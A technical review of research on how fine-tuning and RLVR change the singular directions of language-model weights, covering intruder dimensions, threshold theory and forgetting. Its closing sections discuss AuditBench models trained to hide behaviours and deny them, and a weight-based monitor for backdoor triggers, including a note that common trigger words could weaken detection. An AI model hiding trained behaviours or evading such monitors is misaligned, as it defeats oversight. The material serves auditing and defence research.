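*ISO* includes a similar calibration, on a scale where a random update scores 1. RLVR scored between 1.02 and 1.35, depending on the type of matrix, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that it is not strongly biased toward preserving the spectrum. The supervised stage before it scored between 89 and 1,364, which means it changed the strengths of the directions far more than a random update would. The two stages started from different models, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of the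 training method.

Restoring the original singular values in the RLVR model while keeping its new vectors preserved most of the performance gain. The reverse edit, which kept the new singular values and restored the original vectors, did not produce comparable gains. This difference is less surprising given that the first edit removes only about 3% of the update, and the second keeps little more than that 3%.

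Training experiments provide a stronger test. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training the singular vectors with fixed singular values produced large gains, while training only the singular values produced limited ones. Training both gave an average score of 29.6%, compared with 29.4% for the vectors alone. The singular-value version had one trainable number for every direction in every matrix, far more than the 13 in the smallest successful TinyLoRA adapters. A lack of parameters therefore probably does not explain its poor result, although a better learning rate might have helped. On this evidence, RLVR does more than re-weight fixed pretrained directions, which rules out reuse in the strictest sense for these models, but not in the looser sense that includes rerouting.

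Zhu and colleagues measured how much the singular vectors changed in a vision-language model trained by reinforcement learning in two stages. They kept the strongest 90% of the directions in each matrix and tried to reproduce the trained matrix by recombining only the original input and output directions. This left a median of 87% of the update unexplained, while keeping the old singular values and using the new vectors left only 1.8%. The 1.8% is again about what a random update would give. The 87% depends partly on where they made the cut, since singular values near the 90% mark are probably close together and a small update can swap directions across it.

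The two studies therefore agree better than their descriptions suggest. *The Path Not Taken* finds that the leading singular subspaces rotate only slightly in absolute terms. *ISO* finds that changes to the singular vectors make up nearly all of the update, which is itself very small. Neither result means that RLVR created a new dominant direction.

Low-rank adapters seem to change the singular values much more than full-parameter training does, even under RLVR. *GeoRA* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that rank-16 LoRA shifted the spectrum by 21% of its size in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, while PiSSA shifted it by about 40%. By the same measure, the shift in the full-parameter run in *ISO* was about 0.01%. The models and training settings differ, but a gap of about two thousandfold is large enough to need an independent check. Zhang and colleagues did not count intruders.

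### Matching vectors by position

Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about full fine-tuning. They trained LLaMA3-8B on about 170,000 commonsense questions and compared the singular vectors of randomly chosen layers before and after training. The strongest vectors were nearly orthogonal to the original ones, while the weaker vectors were very similar to theirs. The largest singular values had also grown. They infer that fine-tuning introduces new, task-specific directions at the top of the spectrum.

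They compared the first old vector with the first new one, the second with the second, and so on. This can make an old vector look new. For example, if W is again diag(4, 2, 1) and fine-tuning raises the middle value from 2 to 5, the path from input 2 to output 2 becomes the strongest, so the first two vectors swap places without changing direction. Each then has a cosine of 0 with the old vector in the same position, but a cosine of 1 with the most similar old vector, which is the match used in the intruder count.

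A single real intruder can cause many false ones when singular vectors are matched by position. If it enters at the top of the list, every old vector moves down one place and looks new. Shuttleworth and colleagues saw this kind of shift in the LoRA models when they compared every fine-tuned vector with every pre-trained one.

Reordering might explain the result in LLaMA3-8B. If training had strengthened a few of the leading directions by different amounts, they would have changed places while the weaker vectors kept their positions. This fits both the larger top singular values and the similarity of the weaker vectors. Near-equal singular values alone would not explain the result, because they should disturb the weaker vectors more. But the top vectors themselves may also have changed, and only comparing each one with its best match could settle the question.

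Si and colleagues used their finding to design an adapter called SpecLoRA, which outperformed several other methods on commonsense questions. Its results do not help settle the question, because SpecLoRA was designed to rescale parts of the strongest singular vectors, but the efficient version rescales a block of individual weights in the first rows and columns of the matrix, which have no special connection with those vectors.

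### Input directions that the count leaves out

Best matching can also miss new structure if it covers only one side of the matrix. The intruder algorithm compares only left singular vectors, so it can't detect new input directions. Suppose fine-tuning keeps the strongest output direction at the same strength but pairs it with a random new input direction. The left singular vectors barely change, so the algorithm finds no intruder, even though the top right singular vector is almost orthogonal to the old one. Update B in the three-by-three example is a milder case.

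This omission matters for our question because a mechanism can acquire a new function by responding to a new trigger while producing an output the model already used. Counting new singular vectors on both sides would be easy, since the SVD supplies both sets. *The Path Not Taken* already measures rotation on both sides.

### A new direction and a new computation

An intruder dimension shows that one matrix now has a strong output direction unlike any single singular direction it had before. This describes the change more specifically than a high or low rank does, but it does not show that the direction is new to the model.

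In a transformer, many matrices add their outputs to the residual stream, a shared list of activations that later layers read. A direction that is new to one matrix may be one that another layer has written to since pretraining. In that case, fine-tuning has added another source for an existing signal, and later layers could respond to it exactly as before. Comparing a matrix only with its own earlier version cannot reveal this.

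The number of intruders is also a poor guide to how much the model learned. Shuttleworth and colleagues found no significant correlation between this number and test accuracy (−0.34 for RoBERTa and −0.32 for Llama-2-7B). Models with more intruders did forget more, and weakening the intruders after training often reduced forgetting with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that their full strength is not essential to any newly built mechanism.

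A count of zero intruders doesn't establish reuse either. Update B adds a connection that was missing from the old matrix, yet produces no intruder on either side. Full fine-tuning could likewise build a mechanism from many weak changes spread over several layers, without changing the ten strongest singular vectors of any matrix.

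## When a new singular vector appears: the threshold theory

The learning rate, α and the rank all affected the number of intruders, and they also change the strength of the update's leading directions. Random matrix theory, which studies large matrices of random numbers, predicts how strong an added direction must be to produce a new leading singular vector. Below that threshold, the matrix contains the new direction, but its leading singular vectors don't show it.

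### One direction added to noise

Take a large square matrix W of independent Gaussian numbers, scaled so that its largest singular value is about 2. Now add a rank-one update tuvᵀ, where u and v are random unit vectors and t is the update's strength. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out when such an addition changes the top of the spectrum. For a square matrix, a new singular value appears at the point z above all the old ones where

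φ(z) = 1/t

Here φ(z) is the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over the old singular values σᵢ. It is large when many σᵢ lie just below z, and it falls as z increases.

For Gaussian noise, φ(z) = (z − √(z² − 4))/2. This equals 1 at the top of the spectrum, z = 2, and is less than 1 above it. If t is less than 1, 1/t is more than 1, so the equation has no solution and the largest singular value stays at 2. If t is more than 1, the solution is z = t + 1/t, and the squared cosine between the new leading output vector and u is 1 − 1/t².

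| Strength t of the added direction | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.94 |

The threshold is therefore 1. An update of strength 0.9 does not show up in the leading singular vectors, but it greatly increases the output along u for inputs along v. With a 4096 by 4096 noise matrix alone, such an input typically produces an output along u of strength 1/64, or about 0.016. The update raises this to about 0.9, nearly 60 times as much.

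At strength 1.5, the new leading vector has a cosine of 0.75 with u. The rest of it is spread thinly over thousands of old vectors. Because u was random, u also has only a small cosine with each old vector, so the new leading vector counts as an intruder.

Shuttleworth and colleagues gave a rougher condition. They expected a random addition to create an intruder if it was stronger than the largest singular value of W. That value is 2 here, which is sufficient but twice the strength needed. The condition is also sufficient for other spectra. Every term in the average φ(z) is at least 1/z, so the threshold is never higher than the largest singular value, and it is usually lower.

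How much lower the threshold is depends on how crowded the top of the spectrum is. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that a threshold exists only if the singular values thin out towards the top, as they do in Gaussian noise. If all the singular values equal 1, there is no threshold, and an addition of strength 0.1 raises the largest one to 1.05.

The threshold is sharp only in the limit of very large matrices. *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) simulated 128 by 128 matrices of pure noise and found that 12.9% had a singular value above the theoretical maximum. The paper then set a higher cut-off that noise exceeded only 5% of the time. On the scale used here, an added direction of strength 0.75 passed this cut-off in 9% of trials, one of strength 1.06 in 31%, and one of strength 1.59 in all of them.

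### A threshold for each pretrained matrix

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, applied the theorem to real models by computing φ from the measured singular values of each pretrained matrix. For matrices that may not be square, they use

D(z) = φ(z) × [cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z]

where c is the shorter side divided by the longer one. For a square matrix, D(z) is simply φ(z)². The critical strength is

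t₀ = 1/√D(z)

with z just above the largest singular value.

To compare this with a LoRA adapter, they multiply the finished update by a number s, so that s = 1 is the adapter as trained. Its strongest direction then has strength s(α/r)σ₁(BA), where σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA. It reaches the threshold at

s₀ = t₀ / ((α/r)σ₁(BA))

If s₀ is below 1, the theory predicts that the trained adapter already has an intruder in that matrix. If s₀ is 3, the update would have to be three times as strong to produce one.

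The formula has no parameters fitted to intruder data, but it requires two choices. One is how far above the largest singular value to place z. A real matrix has finitely many singular values, so φ(z) grows without limit as z approaches the largest, and placing z exactly there would always give a threshold of zero. Xie and Alanwar moved z from 0.01% to 3% above the largest singular value and recorded how much t₀ changed. The median change was a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in five models and 3.4 to 4.3 in two others. They had decided to abandon the method if this factor exceeded 10. Even a factor of 2.2 is fairly large, though, because they count a prediction as correct when it is within a factor of two.

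The other choice is how to treat a few isolated, very large singular values. Suppose the noise matrix also has one singular value of 7.4. The threshold is about 7.2 if z is placed 1% above 7.4, and about 1.15 if z is placed 1% above the rest of the spectrum. The lower threshold is more useful for counting intruders, because a new vector with a singular value of 2.2 would rank second, within the top ten. Xie and Alanwar computed both versions and chose in advance to base their main results on the one with z above the largest singular value.

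### Testing the prediction

They trained 18 adapters on seven base models, at ranks 16 and 256, mostly on mathematics. Four of the models are standard transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The others include Mamba-2.8b, which has no attention layers, and OLMoE-1B-7B, which divides its MLP layers into many smaller "experts". For every adapted matrix, they increased s in 25 steps and noted when one of the ten leading output vectors first became an intruder, using a cosine threshold of 0.5. This took 9,840 scans.

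The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value for 82% of matrices. This figure is averaged over adapters so that OLMoE, which supplied almost two thirds of the scans and had the best results, does not dominate it. The theory also distinguished matrices that had intruders at s = 1 from those that did not, with an average AUC of 0.89 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

Xie and Alanwar report two simple alternatives to compare these figures with. One replaces t₀ with the largest singular value, following Shuttleworth and colleagues' condition. The other uses the median threshold measured in an adapter for every matrix in that adapter.

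| Prediction | Within a factor of two | Rank correlation with the measured thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold theory, main version | 82% | 0.66 |
| Threshold theory, average of both versions | 98% | 0.83 |
| Largest singular value | 71% | 0.72 |
| One measured value per adapter | 83% | none |

The main version's predictions are within a factor of two no more often than a constant's, and it ranks the matrices slightly less well than the largest singular value does. Only the largest singular value is a fair baseline, because it needs only the same SVD, while finding the constant requires the measurements that the theory is meant to predict. The paper gives no AUC for the largest singular value.

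The geometric mean of the theory's two versions clearly beats both alternatives. Xie and Alanwar chose it after seeing the results on their own 18 adapters, which is normally a reason to discount it, but it was within a factor of two for 99.7% of matrices on six adapters that other people had trained and published. The main version was within a factor of two for 81% of matrices on those six, and for between 80% and 96% in each group of a second batch of Xie and Alanwar's own runs.

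The work is a recent preprint, and no independent group appears to have replicated it. Some of its headings call the tests pre-registered, but the project fixed the criteria only in its own code, not in an outside registry. The reference list also names Collins, Hase and Raghunathan as Shuttleworth's co-authors, instead of Andreas, Torralba and Sharma, on the paper on which the whole study builds. This careless error does not affect the mathematics.

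Xie and Alanwar hoped to use Wedin's theorem to bound how far the leading directions rotate. Their prediction required at least 30% of matrices to meet the theorem's condition, but none did, because the gaps between the largest singular values are too small in practice.

### Why real intruders appear early

The theorem assumes that the update's directions are unrelated to the pretrained matrix, as random directions would be. Training breaks this assumption, since the gradients depend on the pretrained weights. Intruders typically appeared at a strength 1.2 to 1.5 times smaller than the theory predicts, and the measured threshold was below the prediction in 22 of 24 adapters.

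Xie and Alanwar traced most of this discrepancy to two causes. First, the strongest direction of a trained update overlaps some pretrained directions more than others. Using the measured overlaps in the prediction raised the median ratio of measured to predicted threshold from 0.80 to 0.90. Second, an adapter has several directions, and a weaker one may become an intruder before the strongest does. Checking all of them raised the ratio to 0.95, and the size of the scanning steps could account for the remaining gap.

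The theory works as well as it does partly because LoRA updates usually have only a few strong directions. Ahnouch and Elaachak examined 684 update matrices from 26 public adapters and compared each with randomly shuffled versions of itself. In the median matrix, only one direction was stronger than chance would explain, even though the adapters' nominal ranks went up to 64.

### Updates of equal size

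Size, shape and position are all fixed in a trained adapter, so researchers cannot tell from it which of them matters. Xie and Alanwar therefore built artificial updates for about 24 matrices in Qwen2.5-7B. All the updates for a given matrix had the same total energy, equal to that of a single direction at twice the critical strength. The updates differed in whether that energy was in one direction or several, and in how those directions were oriented relative to the pretrained ones.

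| Energy | Position | Result as s increases |
|---|---|---|
| one direction | random | intruder in every matrix, at a median s of 0.50 |
| 16 directions | random | intruders at about three times that strength |
| one direction | along the strongest pretrained directions | no intruders at any strength |
| several directions | along the strongest pretrained directions | no intruders at any strength |
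| one direction | along weaker pretrained directions | new leading singular value at s ≈ 0.50, but no intruder |

The first result matches the theory exactly, since half of twice the critical strength is the critical strength. With the energy split evenly over 16 directions, each is a quarter as strong, so we would expect intruders to appear at four times the strength. They appeared at only three times the strength, probably because any one of the 16 can cross the threshold first.

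Updates along pretrained directions behave like update A in the three-by-three example, which strengthens an old direction without adding a new one.

These random updates also show that intruders are not evidence of construction, because the updates produced one in every matrix without learning anything from data. To produce an intruder, an update only needs to be strong enough in one direction that is poorly aligned with the old ones.

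### Why full fine-tuning has almost none

Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data and for the same number of steps as the adapters. The participation ratios of the updates were about 385 and 345, so their energy was spread over hundreds of directions. They then removed the part of each update along the leading pretrained directions and measured the strongest direction in what remained. Its median strength was 0.005 of the critical value in Qwen and 0.008 in Llama, which is 100 to 200 times too weak. All 420 matrices were below the threshold. Even so, about 0.5% of the Qwen matrices, which would be a single matrix, had an intruder. None of the Llama matrices did.

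They conclude that LoRA crosses the threshold because it concentrates a similar amount of energy into a few directions, while full fine-tuning spreads it out. This is probably part of the explanation, but their own figures suggest it is not the whole explanation. In an update with a participation ratio of 385, the strongest direction must hold at least 1/385 of the energy. The size of the whole update, which is the square root of its energy, is therefore at most √385, or about 20, times the strength of that direction. If the strongest direction is at 0.005 of the threshold, packing the entire update into one direction would bring it to only about 0.1 of the threshold.

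So either the full fine-tuning updates were also small, or much of their energy lay along the leading pretrained directions, which the measurement leaves out. Small updates would not be surprising, because full fine-tuning usually works best with a learning rate about a tenth of LoRA's. Each of these explanations would keep the intruder count near zero without implying that the model learned less or only re-used old mechanisms.

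The contrast with LoRA also depends on counting only the strongest vectors. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, instead weighted every singular direction by its singular value. They trained a small Qwen model on a mixture of mathematics, translation and instructions in Hausa. Every method that fitted the mixture well, including ordinary training of the same MLP matrices without a rank limit, put most of this weight on directions with no strong pretrained counterpart. Only heavily restricted adapters avoided such directions, and they learned the mixture poorly.

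Spreading out an update reduced forgetting in their experiments while barely changing the share of new directions. They added a term to the training loss that favors adapters with more evenly distributed energy. The share of weight on unmatched directions was 0.97 with this term and 0.96 without it. With a moderate setting of the term, the model's perplexity on wiki text, a measure of prediction error on material like its pretraining data, was 14.7, compared with 19.6 for ordinary LoRA. The model also fitted the training mixture slightly better. This suggests that forgetting depends more on how strong the new directions are than on whether they exist.

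### Crossing the threshold and forgetting

Xie and Alanwar found a similar link when they scaled up trained adapters and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. A rank-256 Llama adapter trained on mathematics had a perplexity of 7.2 at s = 1, 13.7 at s = 2 and more than 15,000 at s = 4. Across 16 adapters, the scale at which perplexity reached 1.5 times the base model's had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the adapter's median intruder threshold. However, an adapter with a larger update will reach both points at a smaller s, so the size of the update could explain much of the correlation.

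To separate the effect of size from the effect of crossing the threshold, the researchers scaled up only some of an adapter's matrices, either those predicted to be above the threshold or those predicted to be below it. The total size of the added change was the same in both conditions. In Mistral-7B, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they scaled up the matrices predicted to be above the threshold, but only to 39 when they scaled up those predicted to be below it, which they describe as a 240-fold difference.

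That comparison is very unbalanced, because 221 of the 224 such matrices in Mistral-7B were above the threshold. One condition therefore changed nearly the whole network, while the other changed three matrices. In Qwen the split was 143 to 53, and perplexity rose by 4.2 in the first condition and 2.7 in the second, a ratio of 1.56. Llama's ratio was about 1.5. The Qwen and Llama ratios are better estimates of the effect, though a random split into groups of the same sizes would have been a useful control.

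Xie and Alanwar also used the thresholds to limit training. They lowered α for each matrix so that its strongest direction should end training at no more than 70% of the critical strength. They predicted the final strength using one constant from an earlier run. They tried this on the rank-256 Mistral adapter, in which 91% of matrices had intruders. HellaSwag is one of the common-sense tests that Biderman and colleagues used to measure forgetting, and the base model scores 62.6% on it.

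| Training of the Mistral adapter | Rise in WikiText-2 perplexity | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 4.71 | 53.4% | 64.6% |
| α limited by the thresholds | 1.77 | 57.8–58.5% | 66.0–68.4% |
| Half the learning rate, no limit | 1.12 | 59.0% | 68.8% |

The limit reduced forgetting by 62% without hurting mathematical performance. But a single lower α for the whole model, matched to the same average strength, worked about equally well, so the separate thresholds for each matrix added little. Halving the learning rate worked at least as well and needed no theory, although the theory could be used to predict that Mistral needed a gentler setting. Qwen was already well below its thresholds, and the limit made almost no difference to it.

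Halving the learning rate also cut the share of matrices with intruders from 91% to 27% without lowering the GSM8K score. Lower learning rates had a similar effect for RoBERTa on MultiNLI.

### What an absence of intruders leaves open

The same training recipe produced intruders at very different rates in different base models. After rank-256 training on mathematics, 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral had intruders, compared with 45% in Mamba and none in OLMo-2. Two repeats on OLMo-2 with other random seeds gave about 1%. The difference is more likely to come from the strength of the updates relative to each model's pretrained spectrum than from new mechanisms, because the same data is unlikely to have created new mechanisms almost everywhere in Mistral and none in OLMo-2.

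A count of zero could therefore mean that the update was too weak in any one direction, too spread out, or too well aligned with the old directions. In each case, training could still have built a new connection. The update of strength 0.9 in the noise example is too weak to be detected, even though it makes one path nearly 60 times stronger.

A new connection of any strength can go undetected if it aligns with pretrained singular directions. Suppose fine-tuning links one pretrained input direction to the output direction that W had paired with a different input. This generalizes update B. The change affects only two of the old output directions, so the two new singular vectors must lie in the plane they span. Any unit vector in that plane has a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of those two directions. At a cosine threshold of 0.5, neither new vector can count as an intruder, even if the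 new link becomes the strongest in the matrix.

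## What happens to behaviour when singular directions are removed or kept

Counting intruders does not show how they affect a model's behaviour, so Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the strength of intruders in fine-tuned models, without further training, and measured the effect on task performance and forgetting.

### Weakening the intruders

In every matrix that had an intruder, they picked the one with the largest singular value and replaced the fine-tuned matrix with

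W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Here σᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ are the intruder's strength, output direction and input direction in the SVD of W + ΔW. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the intruder and 2 doubles its strength. Any other intruders in the same matrix keep their strength, and matrices without intruders keep their fine-tuned weights.

The table shows percentage changes from the unedited model for the Llama-2-7B adapters that Biderman and colleagues trained on mathematics and code instructions. Forgetting here is the rise in prediction loss on text similar to the pretraining data, so −33.3 means a third of that rise disappeared.

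| Adapter | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, r = 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| Mathematics, r = 64 | +0.3 | −14.2 | −5.8 | −29.1 |
| Mathematics, r = 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| Code, r = 16 | −0.1 | −13.2 | −1.6 | −37.5 |
| Code, r = 64 | +0.3 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −12.7 |
| Code, r = 256 | −0.9 | −7.0 | −4.3 | −12.8 |

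At rank 256 on mathematics, reducing the strongest intruders to 30% of their strength cut forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy by only 0.1%. At rank 16, the same reduction lowered accuracy by 15%. That loss is too large to dismiss, but differences of a percent or two mean little because GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems and HumanEval only 164.

Intruders therefore contribute to the learned skill, at least in small adapters. A rank-16 update has few other directions that could compensate for their loss, whereas a rank-256 update may have many. The effect was also larger at lower rank in RoBERTa, where cutting the intruders to a tenth of their strength lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by 18.7% at rank 1 and by 5.1% at rank 8. The rank-1 model still scored about 70%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. Much of the remaining accuracy probably came from the output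 classifier and the matrices without intruders, which the intervention left unchanged.

Removing an intruder also removes more than fine-tuning added. The fine-tuned matrix turns vᵢ into σᵢuᵢ, so at λ = 0 it gives zero output for an input along vᵢ, although the pretrained matrix gave a nonzero one. In the square noise matrix of the previous section, adding a direction of strength 2 produces an intruder with a singular value of 2.5, of which 1.5 comes from the addition and 1.0 from the old matrix. Setting λ to 0.4 would restore the original strength between vᵢ and uᵢ, and any lower value would also remove part of the old matrix's contribution. This may be why weakening the intruders further stopped helping in the rank-1 RoBERTa models. On MultiNLI, forgetting fell by 14.5% at λ = 0.3 but by only 13.3% at λ = 0.1.

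### Are intruders worse than the rest of the update?

As a control in RoBERTa, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled a neighbour of each intruder, meaning a pretrained singular vector with a similar singular value. Weakening the neighbours increased forgetting and reduced task accuracy more sharply than weakening the intruders did. Weakening just any strong direction therefore does not give the same benefit.

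But the neighbours belong to the pretrained matrix, so this control can't show whether intruders do more damage than the rest of ΔW. To find out, we would also need to know what happens when the whole update shrinks. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), an audit of two medical language models, reports this for different kinds of updates. Adding only half of each update to its base model kept about 87% of the gain on medical questions. On tests where the full specialist had become worse, it also undid 74% of the losses in one model and 79% in the other. Those tests were selected because their scores had fallen, so some of the losses may have been chance. Still, the trade-off resembles the one for intruders, and weakening an update might reduce forgetting whichever of its directions we weaken.

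Shuttleworth and colleagues also strengthened the intruders. At λ = 1.5, RoBERTa's task accuracy stayed about the same while forgetting rose considerably. They take this as evidence that intruders are specialised to the fine-tuning task. Flat accuracy is weak evidence for this, because accuracy would also stay flat if the intruders did nothing for the task or if their contribution had already reached its limit. And if an intruder responded only to task inputs, strengthening it should not make the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

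### Forgetting across runs and across tasks

The number of intruders also correlates with forgetting. The rank correlation was 0.971 in RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI at different learning rates, with several checkpoints per run, and 0.59 across checkpoints of the Llama-2-7B models. Task accuracy had no clear link with the number of intruders.

The 0.971 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the size of the update could explain much of it, as with Xie and Alanwar's correlation, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent. The scaling experiment is better evidence of cause because it changes the intruders while leaving most of the model unchanged.

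Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested what happens when intruder dimensions accumulate. They trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn: MultiNLI, duplicate question detection, sentiment, social common sense, pronoun resolution and fact checking. After each task they merged the LoRA adapter into the weights and started a new one. They also tested the model on all six tasks, retraining a separate output classifier for each so the scores would reflect what the rest of the network had retained.

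LoRA and full fine-tuning began with equal accuracy on MultiNLI. As training moved to later tasks, every LoRA model lost accuracy on earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model did, and the models with the lowest ranks lost it fastest. Each task added new intruder dimensions to the LoRA models, while full fine-tuning largely preserved the pretrained singular vectors.

The lower-rank adapters also trained at higher learning rates, as in the single-task experiments, so intruders may not fully explain their faster decline. With rank held fixed, high-rank adapters had more intruders and forgot more of the earlier tasks at α = 8 than at α = 2r. This also links intruders to forgetting, but α affects the size of the update too. A more direct test would be to weaken the accumulated intruders and check whether performance on the old tasks recovers.

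### Needed, sufficient and new

Experiments like these can support the claim that a direction is needed, sufficient or new. A direction is needed if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if the behaviour appears when only that part of the update is kept. It is new if the pretrained model did not already use it in the same way.

Suppose a unit switches on when its input reaches 1, and that after fine-tuning, two directions each supply 1. Either direction is enough on its own, so neither is necessary. If the unit switches on only at 2, both are necessary. In both cases, removing or keeping directions would give the same results whether fine-tuning had created the two directions or strengthened existing ones from 0.5 to 1.

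The rank-256 mathematics adapter could be like the first case. Its strongest intruders are not needed at full strength, but they might be enough for much of the skill without the other directions. Testing this would require keeping them and deleting the rest of the update.

### Keeping only the strongest direction in RLVR

The finding that the rank-1 part of an RLVR update gives almost all of its reasoning gain depends on a detail of the procedure, which Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, explain. Before adding the rank-1 part to the base model, they multiply it by

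‖ΔW‖ / σ₁

where ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the summed squared singular values. This makes the rank-1 part as large as the whole update. If the strongest direction holds 1% of the energy, for example, the factor is 10.

The factor is necessary because, according to the paper, the rank-1 part would be too weak to take effect at its original strength. In the models examined, the update's spectrum starts with one large value and then falls slowly, so almost all the energy is in the long tail rather than in the strongest direction. Calling that direction sufficient is therefore misleading unless we add that it must be made stronger than it was after training.

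Ye and colleagues tested how the rank-1 edit affected other abilities in five models. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B and for the instruct model it apparently started from. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro test knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and SafetyBench tests knowledge of safety.

| Model | IFEval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
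| Instruct model | 78.7 | 74.6 | 45.0 | 78.3 |
| After RLVR | 78.2 | 74.3 | 52.9 | 77.4 |
| Rank-1 part only, rescaled | 74.6 | 71.2 | 49.6 | 73.2 |

The edited model scored three to four points lower than the RLVR model on every test. Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions preserve general abilities. But the instruct model has none of these directions and still matches the RLVR model on three of the four tests, so the losses on those three tests must come from the enlarged rank-1 part. The weaker directions might partly offset that part, or it might simply be too strong. On MMLU-Pro, where RLVR improved the score, the rank-1 part kept only 58% of the gain. That share is approximate because each score is uncertain by one to two points.

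Three other Qwen-family models also scored lower, except that one of them gained on IFEval. A Llama-3.1-8B model improved after the edit, with its SafetyBench score rising from 45.2 to 66.1 and its MMLU score from 61.5 to 67.8. Of the five models, only this one had supervised fine-tuning both before and after reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues suggest that discarding most of the update removed damage from the supervised stages, but warn that the edit may also have removed some of the reasoning gain.

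Ye and colleagues also applied the restriction during training. Every ten steps, they kept only the rank-1 part of the accumulated update and continued from there. They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way to combine numbers to reach a target, and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. Both models earned clearly less reward on the training problems than with ordinary GRPO, but did only slightly worse on the test problems. They infer that the weaker directions raise the training reward without helping much on new problems. Restricting the update during training is a better test of whether the rank-1 part is sufficient than editing a finished model, because the model can adapt to the restriction. However, the restricted models did markedly worse on SafetyBench.

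More than one direction may be sufficient for the same behaviour. Ye and colleagues compared the rank-1 part of a full update with a rank-1 LoRA adapter trained by reinforcement learning. The two had almost no overall similarity, although their output directions were closer than their input directions. If the adapter learned the task about as well, which is what Thinking Machines Lab found for rank-1 adapters, then quite different single directions can each be sufficient for the task, and neither is necessary.

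### Rank-one models that reveal hidden behaviours

AuditBench is a set of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to people from one company. Some models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents that describe it, and others from chat transcripts that show it. Researchers then trained each model not to admit to the behaviour. All 56 models use LoRA adapters.

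In 2026, researchers reduced every matrix in these adapters to its strongest singular direction, then asked each model 15 general questions about any unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours, and a trial succeeded if one of them was right. The success rate was 85–98% for the document-trained models and 18–38% for the transcript-trained ones.

In the adapter examined most closely, most of the updates had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the strongest direction in each of those held at least half of the energy. Keeping only that direction is therefore a much milder edit than in RLVR, where most of the energy is in the other directions. The researchers suggest that the strongest direction holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the effects of training against confession. They acknowledge that this is speculative, because gradient descent need not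 give each behaviour its own direction.

The gap between the two groups may have little to do with singular vectors. Before the training against confession, the document-trained models admitted to their behaviours 59% of the time and the transcript-trained models 10.5%, presumably because a model trained on descriptions of its own behaviour is better able to describe it. We would therefore still expect a large gap if the edit only undid the later training. The transcript-trained adapters also had higher stable ranks, so the edit may have removed more of the behaviour itself.

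Shrinking the whole adapter by the same amount would be a useful comparison, because any weakening might remove the effect of the training against confession before it removes the behaviour.

The method also failed on an adapter that had learned to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, the model that scores answers during training. The investigator identified none of the biases from the rank-1 version, which keeps only the strongest direction. It identified three from the rank-2 and rank-3 versions, but only the rank-3 version led it to suggest that reward models were involved.

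### Directions as alarms

A direction can also be informative about a behaviour without being sufficient to produce it. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the leading directions of ΔW to detect when a model is using something it learned in fine-tuning. In each layer, they take the 20 strongest output directions of the update to the attention block's output matrix, and 20 more from the update to the MLP's output matrix. As the model runs, they compute the cosine between its activations at each token and each of these directions. They record the lowest and highest values on ordinary conversations, and flag a new input if its values fall outside that range.

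False alarms become rarer as the ranges widen. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the nth input has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low along any given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 inputs. In practice the rate can be much lower, because one unusual input often sets new highs or lows along many directions at once.

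Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoored models, which answer harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. They also tested models that other researchers had trained to forget a topic or to break off harmful answers.

| Model | Share detected | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor, LoRA, multiple triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
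| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, two trigger types | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, multiple triggers | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Backdoor, poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Circuit breaker against harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% |

Zhong and Raghunathan claim detection rates of 93–100% for backdoors, which leaves out a result of 66.7%. They attribute that result to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so widened the normal range. Detection was much better with other triggers. Their explanation is plausible, but it means an attacker could weaken detection by deliberately choosing common words.

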